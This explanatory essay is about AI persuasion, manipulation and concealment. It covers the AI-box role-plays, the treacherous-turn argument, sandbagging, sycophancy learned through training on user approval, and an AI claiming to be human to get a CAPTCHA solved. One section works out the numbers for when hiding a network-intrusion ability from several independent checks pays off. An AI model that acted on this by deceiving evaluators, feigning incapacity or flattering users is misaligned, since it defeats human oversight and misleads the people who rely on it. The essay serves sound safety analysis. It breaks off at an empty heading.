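# Whether AI persuades only by rational argument, and whether it could hide its capabilities while winning users' trust

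## What counts as rational persuasion, manipulation and concealment

People change each other's minds with evidence and argument, and also with charm, pressure and lies. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can produce all of these in fluent text and adapt each reply to what the user has just written. Researchers call the resulting influence on people's beliefs and actions "AI persuasion". An old question about advanced AI is whether a capable system pursuing a goal would persuade people only with honest reasons, or would use whatever worked best, including emotional pressure and deception. Another is whether such a system could appear less capable than it is while making itself useful, until people trusted it with more than they should.

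Both questions depend on words that people use loosely. If every appeal to feeling counts as manipulation, most charity adverts are manipulative, and finding that a chatbot is too means little. Counting only outright lies would leave out guilt trips. The definitions below come mainly from research at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot on about 10,000 people. It took its concepts from an earlier taxonomy in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024).

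### The main terms

El-Sayed and colleagues treat influence as the broadest category. It includes coercion, which works through "irresistible incentives" such as an imminent threat of violence, and exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of a person's circumstances. It also includes persuasion, which is influence on a belief or an action that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Persuasion includes both rational persuasion and manipulation.

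Rational persuasion changes a person's mind with relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. Akbulut and colleagues add that the persuader's goals must be transparent and that the person must have room to deliberate, so that persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the person's own scrutiny.

Manipulation works by getting around a person's capacity to reason, or by weakening it. For El-Sayed and colleagues, an AI output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

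- it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what the user believes, prefers or does;
- it does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information;
- it is likely to damage the user's autonomy or the quality of the user's decision.

The last condition limits the definition to wordings that lead people to make worse decisions. This matters because almost any way of wording a choice triggers some bias.

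Deception is a form of manipulation in which the persuader deliberately causes a false belief. Much manipulation involves no deception. For example, a salesman who exploits a widower's loneliness may never say anything untrue.

Nudging changes the setting in which someone chooses but leaves all the options open, as when a cafeteria manager puts the fruit at eye level. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as separate from manipulation, but that distinction is contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes a surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% death rate because patients then agree to the operation more often. Both figures are true, and philosophers have not settled whether this is manipulation.

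They also disagree about what manipulation is. Some hold that it bypasses reason, others that it is a kind of trickery, and others that it is pressure too weak to count as coercion. One popular version of the first view makes secrecy essential. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, adopts this version. But the target of a guilt trip or constant nagging usually knows what is going on. The three conditions above do not mention secrecy, so an open guilt trip can meet them, which seems right.

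Definitions of lying and deceiving normally refer to what the speaker believes and intends, so they are hard to apply to a language model, which may not believe or intend anything. Jones and Bergen avoid this problem by defining "strategic deception" in terms of behaviour. A system deceives strategically if it can give true output under some instructions or incentives but gives misleading output under others, where misleading is advantageous. A chatbot that gets a date wrong because it learned the date imperfectly in training does not meet this definition.

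### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Manipulation can hurt people in two ways. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, regardless of the consequences. Outcome harm is a bad consequence, such as lost money or illness. On the DeepMind account, manipulation always involves process harm, while rational persuasion involves none.

Rational persuasion can still lead to harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine an AI system that uses good arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, after which the person develops an eating disorder. Manipulation can also have a good result. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man uses a manipulative tactic to stop a woman from going back to an abusive partner. He was probably right to do it, but it would have been better to find an honest way.

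Researchers need to measure process harm and outcome harm differently. Akbulut and colleagues used manipulative cues, which are recognisable tactics such as a false promise, as a proxy for process harm. They called the share of a model's replies that contained a cue its "propensity". As a proxy for outcome harm, they measured how much people changed their beliefs and behaviour, which they called "efficacy". Propensity and efficacy did not reliably rise together, as a later section discusses.

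*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's public announcement of the study, describes manipulation as exploiting people's vulnerabilities to trick them "into making harmful choices". Like some legal definitions, this wording requires a harmful outcome. Read strictly, it would exclude a lie that sold somebody a product they turned out to love. The research paper's definition would include that lie, and it is much better suited to the question of how a system persuades.

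### One sale, four messages

Suppose that a budgeting app includes an AI assistant, and that the company has instructed it to sell subscriptions. A subscription costs $10 a month and covers unlimited exports of financial reports. Without one, each export costs $1. A certain user made 14 exports last month, because of a tax return, but makes four in a normal month. The assistant might send any of these messages:

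1. An honest argument. It gives the figures for both months, mentions that the company profits from subscriptions, and explains that the plan pays off only above ten exports a month.
2. A true but one-sided argument. "You spent $14 on exports last month. The subscription would have cost you $10."
3. A false deadline. The price doubles at midnight, according to the assistant, though the company has no such plan.
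4. An appeal to guilt. After all the free help the user has had, turning the offer down would let a small team down.

The honest argument is rational persuasion. The user can check every part of it and, in this case, would probably say no.

The false deadline is deception, and it matches "false urgency", one of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted. If the price really had been about to double, the same sentence would have been useful information.

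The appeal to guilt is manipulation even if the team is small and the help was free, because it makes an ordinary refusal feel like a wrong done to somebody. But according to the Stanford entry, making a person feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues defined the guilt cue without regard to whether the guilt is deserved, so a count of guilt appeals may include some fair ones.

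People disagree about the one-sided argument. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to give a mistaken impression. It separates this from lying by omission, because someone who palters steers the listener instead of just keeping quiet. By this definition the message deceives, because the user comes away thinking that the subscription saves money, when in a normal month it would cost $6 more than paying per export.

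Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, is similarly strict. Its published description of how Claude should behave, in the version online in May 2026, lists "selective emphasis" and technically true statements among the ways of creating false impressions that Claude should never use. El-Sayed and colleagues are less strict. They list cherry-picking as a mechanism of persuasion, but place it under changes to the choice environment, a group they rate as an intermediate risk of harm, below deception. Jones and Bergen use the selective choice of facts as their example of a case where there may be no clear line at all. In the DeepMind experiment, every participant received one-sided material, including those who never spoke to the AI. The researchers did not count this as a tactic, and none of their eight cues concerned the selection of facts.

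A decent argument against the strict view is that a lawyer's closing speech leaves out whatever helps the other side but misleads nobody, because the jury knows what a closing speech is and will hear the opponent's as well. Anthropic similarly holds that if a user asks Claude for a persuasive essay, the essay is not a lie, since both parties understand that it is not a sincere statement of Claude's views. The two most important considerations seem to be whether the listener knows they are hearing one side and whether the missing fact would reverse the conclusion. The user of the budgeting app takes the assistant for an adviser, and the missing fact reverses the conclusion, so that message looks like deception. A chatbot arguing for a tax policy is often much harder to classify. A trial in which accurate facts changed people's minds therefore does not by itself show that the persuasion was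 rational.

### When emotion is a reason

Fear proportionate to a real danger is a reason to act. A doctor who frankly describes lung cancer to a heavy smoker both frightens and informs the patient. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning includes relevant emotional information, and the Stanford entry points out that graphic pictures of the effects of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when viewers learn nothing new from them.

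The philosopher Robert Noggle suggested in 1996 that emotions, like beliefs, have standards to meet. An emotion falls short if it does not suit the situation, much as a belief does if it is false. On his view, an emotional appeal is manipulative when the speaker is trying to bring about an unsuitable emotion. DeepMind's definition of an appeal to fear fits this idea, since it applies only where the speaker exaggerates or invents a danger. Anthropic likewise permits Claude to appeal to emotions in ways that are "accurate and relevant".

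This sensible rule means that nobody can spot manipulation by tone alone, because the reader has to know how large the danger really is. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to label the cues in their transcripts. It agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with human labellers on only 57% of deliberately difficult ones.

### What a system can hide

Concealment can concern a system's ability, its aim, or the fact that it is an AI.

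Capability concealment means making an ability look weaker to users or testers than it is. The form that worries evaluators most is sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below one's ability on a test. A low score proves little by itself, because a model that can't do a task and a model that holds back may give the same answers. As with strategic deception, testing for concealment requires comparing the same system under different instructions or incentives, and the evidence has to show that it does better when these change.

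A hidden objective is a goal that a system pursues in a conversation without telling the user. In the finance part of the DeepMind trial, the researchers instructed the AI to push one of two funds. Participants believed they were trying out an AI investment platform, so they knew they were talking to a machine, but they didn't know about this instruction. Even a perfectly accurate argument for that fund would not have counted as rational persuasion, which requires the persuader's goals to be transparent.

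An AI hiding that it is an AI is the simplest case to recognise. El-Sayed and colleagues cite an incident that OpenAI reported in 2023, in which a language model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The model told the person that it was a human with impaired vision.

Keeping something private is different from misleading people about it. Under Anthropic's rules, a business may give Claude another name and personality, and Claude may decline to confirm which model the product uses. But Claude may not pursue hidden agendas or tell someone who sincerely asks that it is human. Openness about one matter also does not guarantee openness about others. For example, a label identifying a chatbot as an AI does not show users what the chatbot can do or whose interests it serves.

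### How a trial measures persuasion

In most of the experiments, researchers ask participants for an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, randomly assign them to a conversation with the AI or to a control group, and then ask again. The control group is necessary because answers drift between the two questions even when nobody tries to change them. Random assignment makes that drift about equal in both groups on average, so the researchers can subtract it.

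These figures, which are invented, show the two common ways of reporting the result:

| Invented trial | AI group | Control group | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in agreement, 0–100 scale | +13 | +1 | Effect of 12 percentage points |
| Share of people who changed sides | 50% | 30% | Difference of 20 percentage points |
| Odds of changing sides | 0.50 ÷ 0.50 = 1.00 | 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43 | Odds ratio of about 2.3 |

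The percentage-point effect is the change in the AI group minus the change in the control group, here 13 − 1 = 12. This is an average, so everyone may have moved by 12 points, or a fifth of the people may have moved by 60 and the rest not at all.

The odds of an event are the share of people it happened to divided by the share it did not happen to. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. In the invented trial, 50 ÷ 30, or about 1.7, times as many people changed sides in one group as in the other. The odds ratio is about 2.3, which readers often mistake for that multiple. An odds ratio also does not show how common the event was. A rise from 1% to 2.3% of people gives a ratio of about 2.3 too, but would matter far less in most settings.

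Two design choices can change the measured effect considerably: what the control group does and what counts as a change of mind. In the DeepMind trial, the control group read cards that argued for one side, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to reading. If the control group had read nothing on the topic, the same chatbot would probably have looked more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues recorded a "flipped belief" when someone who began on the opposite side from the AI crossed the midpoint of the scale, so a move from 49 to 51 counted but a move from 10 to 45 did not.

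## The argument of 2002 to 2014 that a capable system would use whatever works and hide its strength

The trials that measure AI persuasion date from the 2020s, but the two arguments they bear on took shape between 2002 and 2014. No machine could then converse well enough to be worth testing, and the arguments were based on role-play, economic theory and invented scenarios.

### The AI-box role-plays

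One early proposal for making an advanced AI safe was to seal it inside a computer whose only link to the world was a text channel to its makers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thought that a mind much better than a human one would talk its makers into letting it out. People kept telling him that nothing an AI said could change their minds once they had decided. In 2002 he offered to test this by playing the AI himself.

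In the game, one player is the AI and the other is a gatekeeper with sole power to release it. They type to each other in a private channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper has not released the AI by the end, the AI player pays a small forfeit. Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 in July. Both let him out, as he recounts in a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*

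Those two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky then wrote a protocol, and he says he had already followed its restrictions on the AI player. The AI player may not offer anything of value in the real world, such as $100 after the game, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count. The gatekeeper must keep talking but may resist in any way, including by dropping out of character or simply refusing to be convinced. The AI player is not bound by the usual ethical limits on argument. It also decides the results of the gatekeeper's tests. If the gatekeeper asks to read the AI's source code, the AI player can make it up, because the assumption is that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts.

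Yudkowsky later played three more games, after people began offering stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. His overall record of three wins in five games would fit a true success rate from about 15% to 95%, even if his opponents had been a random sample of people, which they were not.

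Other players have had mixed results. The pseudonymous Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported two wins and rewrote the rules. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports a gatekeeper's defeat. But in the discussion under *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, a gatekeeper who claimed never to have lost attributed this to playing to win. Another reader planned to answer every offer with the same refusal and put up with two hours of boredom.

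The protocol forbids the players to reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky's reason is that anyone who read a transcript would say they would not have fallen for it. The only hint he has given about his method is that he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way".

The gatekeepers had said that they could not imagine giving in, but some did, so that kind of confidence is a poor guide to what a person will do. The secrecy rules out almost any other conclusion. A gatekeeper might have yielded to a good argument, to emotional pressure, or to the thought that losing would help publicise a real danger. The role-plays therefore cannot show whether manipulation worked better than honest reasoning. Yudkowsky calls them "strictly anecdotal evidence".

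It is also hard to say whether a real gatekeeper would do better or worse. The players knew they were typing to Yudkowsky and that letting him out would cost them $10 or $20. People with more at stake do hold firm, and most prisoners never talk their way out of prison. But a real gatekeeper would have to hold out for years, against something more capable than a human volunteer.

### Why a chess robot would want to get out

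The role-plays assumed that the AI wanted to leave, which needs explaining if its makers have given it a harmless goal. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, offered an explanation in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a presentation of the paper, he gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess.

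A robot whose goal is to play chess can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to take other people's. It would play less chess if somebody changed its goal, so it has a reason to protect that goal. The same reasoning applies to nearly any other goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, a recent restatement from If Anyone Builds It, compares these intermediate goals to fuel stops, because almost all drivers need petrol wherever they are going.

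Omohundro expected such a system to regard restrictions as "problems to solve". If its operators locked it out of its own code, it would look for a way around the lock, and if they gave it a revulsion to modifying itself, it might build a second machine to do the modified computing. He also thought the chess robot would have no qualms about manipulating people.

Much of this follows from Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Such a system will make a false promise whenever that is the most likely way to succeed. Omohundro relied on a theorem from economics to show that real systems would come to fit the definition. An agent with inconsistent preferences can waste resources, like someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles. A system able to improve itself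 would try to remove these inconsistencies, and would end up acting as if it were maximising a single measure of value.

However, the theorem is about consistency and doesn't specify what an agent values. An agent that highly values honesty for its own sake can be perfectly consistent. The argument therefore shows that a system would be tempted to manipulate if its goal gave honesty no weight. Whether developers will build such systems is a separate question. Some early critics went further, including the AI researcher Mark Waser, who argued in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics. Omohundro's own conclusion was milder than his chess robot example suggests. He thought that careful designers could make these systems wise as well as intelligent by building human values into them.

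### Honest argument as a lower bound

The claim that a capable persuader would use whatever works has a simple mathematical core. Let M be the set of all messages that a system could send, and H the set of those that make an honest argument. Let p(m) be the probability that message m persuades the listener. Every honest argument is also a message, so H is part of M, and therefore:

(highest p(m) in M) ≥ (highest p(m) in H)

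A system that is free to say anything can still make the best honest argument, so rational persuasion sets a lower bound on how persuasive it could be. In 2026 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, used this to argue that very intelligent models will probably be more persuasive than any human, since even their honest arguments will be better than ours.

The inequality is true by definition, but it doesn't establish how large the gap between the two sides is, and the gap may be zero. Its size probably depends on what the system is arguing for. If the claim is true and the evidence is good, the most effective message may well be an honest one. But honest argument can provide almost no support for a false claim or an action that would ruin the listener, so any success in those cases has to come from other methods.

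The inequality is also about the best message that exists, which a system may fail to find. A system that tries many tactics without knowing which work could do worse than one that sticks to the facts.

Getting caught also has a cost. In the budgeting app example, suppose an honest argument for the subscription persuades 40% of users. A false deadline persuades 48%, but 10% of users discover the lie. Let a sale be worth 1, and let each discovery cost the company c.

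- Honest argument: 0.40
- False deadline: 0.48 − 0.10c

Honesty and deception pay equally when c = 0.8, so honesty pays better if each discovery costs more than 0.8 of a sale. A refund and a bad review might easily cost that much. An anonymous scammer who will never deal with the victim again may lose nothing from being discovered.

Lying becomes less attractive when the assistant deals with the same user repeatedly, if a user who catches it in a lie never listens to it again. Even if being caught costs the company nothing directly, over ten separate offers honest argument brings in 4 sales on average, while using a false deadline every time brings in about 3.1. A persuader who knows there will be exactly ten offers can make about 4.1 sales by being honest in the first eight and lying in the last two. Each lie adds 0.08 of a sale now but carries a 10% risk of losing all later sales, so in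 this example honesty is the better policy until the expected remaining sales fall below 0.8.

### How far words can go

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, lists six abilities that an AI could use to take control of the world: social manipulation, strategy, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists the uses of social manipulation as escaping human control, winning support and steering what people do. Bostrom calls an ability a "superpower" only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined.

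The summary also quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in power. Bostrom expected a superintelligent machine to compare to humans as humans compare to mice. Davis asked what would follow if it compared to humans more as an elephant compares to a mouse.

In 2026, LessWrong contributors debated the same disagreement, but only about persuasion. The contributor who used the lower-bound argument thinks that people overrate manipulation. On this view, the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that is in their interest and show them that it is. The contributor's example is Lyndon Johnson, the future US president, who as Democratic leader in the Senate treated all 203 committee seats as potential trades and persuaded senators to swap into seats they valued more. Many of them disliked and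 distrusted him, but his deals were good, and he gained enormous influence. An AI that knew what millions of people wanted could find far more such deals.

An AI that gained power by offering people good deals would be dangerous even if it never lied. Each person would gain from their own deal, though all of them might prefer that the AI did not become so powerful. Anyone who refused would give up that gain and do almost nothing to stop others from accepting. But if the AI did not disclose that it was seeking power, it would have a hidden objective, and even its most generous offers would not count as rational persuasion.

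Another participant objected that exaggeration and lies are much easier than finding real benefits. Public health campaigns have told people the truth about food and exercise for years, yet fad diets spread faster. The reply was that fad diets do give people something, such as a feeling of control or belonging, while the campaigns offer a trade that most people don't want. Lies also destroy credibility in repeated dealings, as in the ten offers above. The point about credibility is a good one, but if a person's interest includes whatever they find appealing at the time, flattery serves it too. Persuasion could then work mostly by offering people what they want and still be dishonest.

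A different contributor doubts that any text can compel someone to act. The economist Bryan Caplan has said that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. The contributor mostly agrees, and adds that intelligence cannot always make up for limited means. A superhuman chess program that had to play with half its pieces would lose to a mediocre human. A confined chatbot has only words. It can't offer money, status or company in the ordinary way, and the listener can close the laptop. Even if certain sounds could trigger an exact action in a particular person, finding them might take far more data about that person's brain than a conversation gives, or more computation than any machine could do. The contributor would be surprised if an AI were more persuasive than a charismatic leader who could speak to huge numbers of people individually.

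An evolutionary argument supports the same conclusion. Persuading other people has long mattered to human reproduction, and mathematics has not, so AI may have less room to surpass humans at persuasion than at mathematics.

The main reply to these arguments about upper limits is that an AI would not need to come near them. Lenin and Napoleon gained power over whole countries with human abilities. An AI only slightly better than people could support many ambitious humans at once and give more help to those who were succeeding. In a milder version, which doesn't require anyone to believe anything bizarre, an AI gives a politician excellent advice for months. It then falsely reports that a longtime aide is working against the politician, and supplies documents to match.

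Sceptics answered that Lenin and Napoleon were also lucky in their circumstances, and that societies, unlike software, notice new methods of gaining power and push back. In response to the example of the politician, one sceptic pointed out that human advisers have always had biases and agendas, and that democracies have survived them. The same sceptic thought the example was about people deferring to a competent adviser and had little to do with persuasive skill.

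That seems right, and it makes the example more worrying, because an AI with no special skill with words could do the same. Doubts about ten magic words hardly weaken the example. The politician's case depends on how much trust the adviser has built up and whether anyone checks its claims against sources it does not control. The political trials of 2024 to 2026 directly tested a separate question, whether current models argue better than human experts.

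### The treacherous turn

The politician's adviser was useful for months before it lied. Bostrom had built a scenario on this pattern in the part of *Superintelligence* reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In it, AI systems begin operating trains, cars and military drones. They have accidents at first, but smarter systems have fewer, and people conclude from good data that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. Researchers then test a far more general AI in a sealed environment. It behaves better as it becomes more capable, so they let it out, with disastrous results.

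In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, then acts on its own values without warning once it is strong enough. He writes, "When dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." The AI's early safety record is accurate, but it no longer predicts the AI's behavior once the AI is strong, which is when people rely on that record most.

Bostrom describes several ways this could happen, and only some involve pretence from the start. An AI might cooperate in order to survive and grow. It might instead malfunction in some reassuring way and accept being shut down, expecting its makers to draw the wrong lesson and place more trust in a successor with similar goals. Or it might have nothing to hide at first. Suppose an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time, the best way to do this is to give helpful answers, be delightful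 company and earn money. Then the AI becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Earlier tests could not have found a secret plan because the AI did not yet have one.

*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, adds an economic reason for the change. An agent may do best by trading with others while it is weak and by taking what it wants once it is strong.

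*Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, by the legal scholar John Danaher, quotes a passage in which Bostrom suggests that an unfriendly AI might report less progress than it has made and "deliberately flunk some of the harder tests" to avoid causing alarm too soon. If the programmers secretly monitored its code and internal workings, a clever enough AI would suspect this and adjust its thinking. Yudkowsky built the same assumption into his 2002 protocol, which let the AI player decide what the gatekeeper saw in the source code.

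### The concealment argument, premise by premise

The version with deliberate pretence, which *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls "strategic betrayal", rests on four premises:

1. The system has a goal that its overseers would reject if they knew about it.
2. It knows that people are judging it, and that their verdict affects whether they deploy it, retrain it or shut it down.
3. It is patient, so that a later gain can outweigh what it gives up by behaving well now.
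4. It expects a later opportunity, when it will be stronger or people will be watching less closely.

If all four hold, the system does better by seeming acceptable until the opportunity comes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this to *King Lear*. Lear divides his kingdom according to how much each daughter says she loves him, so he learns very little about how much each one does. The two who flatter him get the land and then turn on him, and the one who answers plainly gets nothing.

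People disagree most about the first premise. One critic on LessWrong argues that today's language models are general AI systems that do what people want and are plainly not biding their time, so the evidence already looks different from Bostrom's story. Good behaviour is some evidence that a system is safe, but weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary product. Planes, as *Scheming AIs* remarks, do not try to deceive anyone about when they will crash, but according to the argument, an AI system hiding its strength would behave well too.

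Researchers can test whether the second premise is true of a given model. The third is false for any system whose goals are limited to the present conversation, since waiting would not advance them. Training might produce such a system, but a developer who wants an AI to run long projects will have to train it to pursue later results.

The fourth premise is weaker than Bostrom's story suggests. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) predicts that there will be no single moment when machines overtake people, because AI systems are already superhuman at some tasks and weak at others. A system this uneven would find it hard to tell when it had become strong enough, and might act too early and fail visibly.

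Hiding its strength makes sense for an AI that people can still switch off, but one that could already retaliate might reveal its strength as a deterrent. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro mentioned an exception to his rule that systems protect their goals, which he credited to Carl Shulman. In a conflict, an agent can benefit from adopting a desire to retaliate and then revealing it, because a deterrent only works if the other side knows about it.

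### When hiding an ability pays

Even if all four premises hold, the system must also be able to keep its abilities secret. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a model has become very good at breaking into computer networks. If it shows this in testing, the developer has a 30% chance of leaving it unrestricted. If it hides the ability, it must get through five separate checks, each of which catches it with probability q. If any check catches it, the developer will certainly restrict it.

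If each check has probability q of catching the model, the chance of getting through all five is (1 − q)⁵. For a model whose goal is to stay unrestricted, hiding the ability is the better choice if this chance is greater than 0.30. That requires q to be less than 1 − 0.30^(1/5), or about 21%.

The threshold moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Chance of staying unrestricted after revealing the ability | Number of checks | Hiding pays if each check catches it less than |
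|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 21% of the time |
| 30% | 10 | 11% of the time |
| 30% | 20 | 6% of the time |
| 60% | 5 | 10% of the time |

The last row shows that developers can discourage hiding without improving the checks, by reacting less harshly to what a model reveals. They can also discourage it by treating hiding more harshly. If a model that gets caught loses as much as it would have gained by staying unrestricted, the threshold in the first row drops from 21% to about 8%.

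All of these figures depend on the optimistic assumption that the checks are independent. If all five shared one blind spot, a model that passed the first would pass the rest, and it would benefit from hiding even if each check caught it up to 70% of the time. Five different kinds of check are therefore much more useful than five versions of the same one.

### Why only some abilities would be hidden

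Danaher distinguishes an AI that "plays dumb", hiding its abilities so that nobody sees it as a threat, from one that "plays nice", showing its full abilities but using them only in ways that people like. An AI that seemed incapable of anything would not get far, because developers deploy useful systems and retrain or abandon the rest. A system that is waiting for an opportunity needs developers to keep it running, connect it to other software and give it more to do, and it gets this by being good at the work.

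The prediction is therefore that the system would show the abilities people pay for, such as writing, programming and analysis, and hide the few that would lead them to restrict it, such as breaking into networks or evading monitoring. Bostrom's AI likewise fails only "some of the harder tests". Skill at manipulation would be among the abilities worth hiding, so an AI that expected people to judge its powers of persuasion would have a reason to argue honestly and rather blandly until they stopped judging it.

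Investigators can look for this selectivity because useful and feared abilities often draw on the same skills. A model that is excellent at finding and repairing security flaws should have at least some ability to exploit them, and if it appears to have none, the mismatch needs an explanation. The explanation may be innocent, since developers deliberately train models to refuse dangerous tasks, and a refusal can look like a lack of skill. The tests for sandbagging that began in 2024 had to distinguish trained refusal from deliberate concealment.

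### Whether any test could reassure

In 2015, Danaher himself worried that the treacherous turn proves too much. He compared Bostrom to sceptical theists, religious believers who hold that an evil which looks pointless may serve some purpose of God's that humans cannot grasp. On their view, no amount of apparently pointless suffering counts against God's existence. Bostrom seems to reason similarly that no amount of good behaviour shows that an AI is safe. Danaher pointed out that by this reasoning IBM's Watson, a quiz-playing program, might already be a dangerous intelligence waiting to act. Either that is absurd and Bostrom's idea needs revising, or it is right and people should be far more frightened than Bostrom was and should stop AI research altogether.

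A reply posted on LessWrong avoids both conclusions by treating a passed test as limited evidence of safety. The chance of mimicry sets the limit. Suppose that before testing there is an 80% chance that a system is safe, a 10% chance that it is unsafe and the tests would reveal it, and a 10% chance that it is unsafe but would imitate a safe system perfectly. Passing every test rules out only the second possibility, so the chance that the system is safe rises from 80% to 80 ÷ 90, or about 89%. More tests of the same kind cannot raise it further.

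The limit depends on how likely mimicry was to begin with, and the four premises help us judge that. Watson almost certainly met none of them, so people could take its good behaviour at face value, but they couldn't do the same with a system that plans over months and knows how developers run their tests.

Going beyond the limit requires evidence that a mimic would find hard to fake. Bostrom doubted that looking inside the system would provide it. Critics have replied that it may be very difficult for a system to keep its thoughts useful for a secret plan while making them look innocent to an inspector. Bostrom, as Danaher quotes him, allowed for a short period of weakness, which he called the moment of "the conception of deception", when an AI has realised that it should deceive people but has not yet hidden the realisation. If abilities grow gradually and unevenly, this period could last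 much longer than he expected, because a system would probably have the idea of deceiving people well before it was any good at it.

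## How training on user approval can teach flattery and manipulation, 2022 to 2026

The arguments of 2002 to 2014 concern a system that has a goal and works out how to reach it. A chatbot can pick up manipulative habits without that kind of planning. If developers train it to get higher ratings from people, it learns to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, and people sometimes prefer flattery to accuracy. Researchers call the result sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

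### From ratings to behaviour

Developers first train a chatbot to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and then to imitate example conversations. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the chatbot writes several answers to a question and people say which they prefer. Asking people about every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict people's choices. The chatbot then writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answer that scored well.

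*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and what the reward model predicts that person will think. Training directly optimizes only the reward model's prediction.

Suppose people ask a chatbot to review their retirement plans, and every plan contains a serious mistake. Half of the users know enough to spot it. The figures in this table are invented, and "approval" is the share of users who press the thumbs-up button.

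| Reply | Approval from users who can spot the mistake | Approval from users who cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the mistake | 80% | 55% |
| Praises the plan | 30% | 70% |

A model that can't tell which users would notice the mistake gets 67.5% approval by always explaining it and 50% by always praising the plan, so training makes the model more accurate. A model that can tell gets 75% by explaining the mistake to the users who would have noticed it and praising everyone else's plan. In this example, honesty earns more approval only from users who can check the answer, so a model that reads its users well has more to gain from flattering the rest. If fewer than about 23% of users could spot the mistake, even a model that treated all users alike would get more approval by praising the plan.

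Training can teach a model to flatter users without anyone intending it. If the model occasionally praises a bad plan, training can strengthen that behaviour. Suppose it does so in a fifth of its answers to users who cannot spot the mistake. A simple way to apply a reward is to have the model write N answers and keep the one that scores highest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a mathematical analysis, uses N as a measure of optimisation strength. If the reward model always scores praise higher, the chance that the final answer is praise is 1 − 0.8ᴺ, which is 20% with one answer, 59% with four and 97% with sixteen.

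A model trained on user approval can learn to flatter without having a secret goal, being patient or knowing that anyone is judging it, so none of the premises of the treacherous turn argument has to be true of it. Its flattery may still be manipulation, because intent is not among the three conditions in the DeepMind definition. The model also fits Jones and Bergen's behavioural definition of strategic deception, since it gives true answers when they win approval and misleading ones when they win more.

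### First measurements, 2022 and 2023

Ethan Perez and colleagues built an early test of sycophancy in 2022. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reused the test and explains how it works. A user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question about politics, philosophy or research on language processing. A model whose answers didn't depend on who was asking would agree with the user about half the time, but Perez and colleagues found that chatbots tended to echo the user's view.

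A year later, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for the cause of sycophancy in the human ratings. The researchers took pairs of answers that Anthropic had collected, described each pair by 23 features, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had found more helpful. The model predicted about 71.3% of new pairs correctly, roughly as good as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. With the other features held equal, people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs.

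This made the approval explanation plausible, but it did not show that RLHF could make a model better at misleading people who were trying to find the right answer.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

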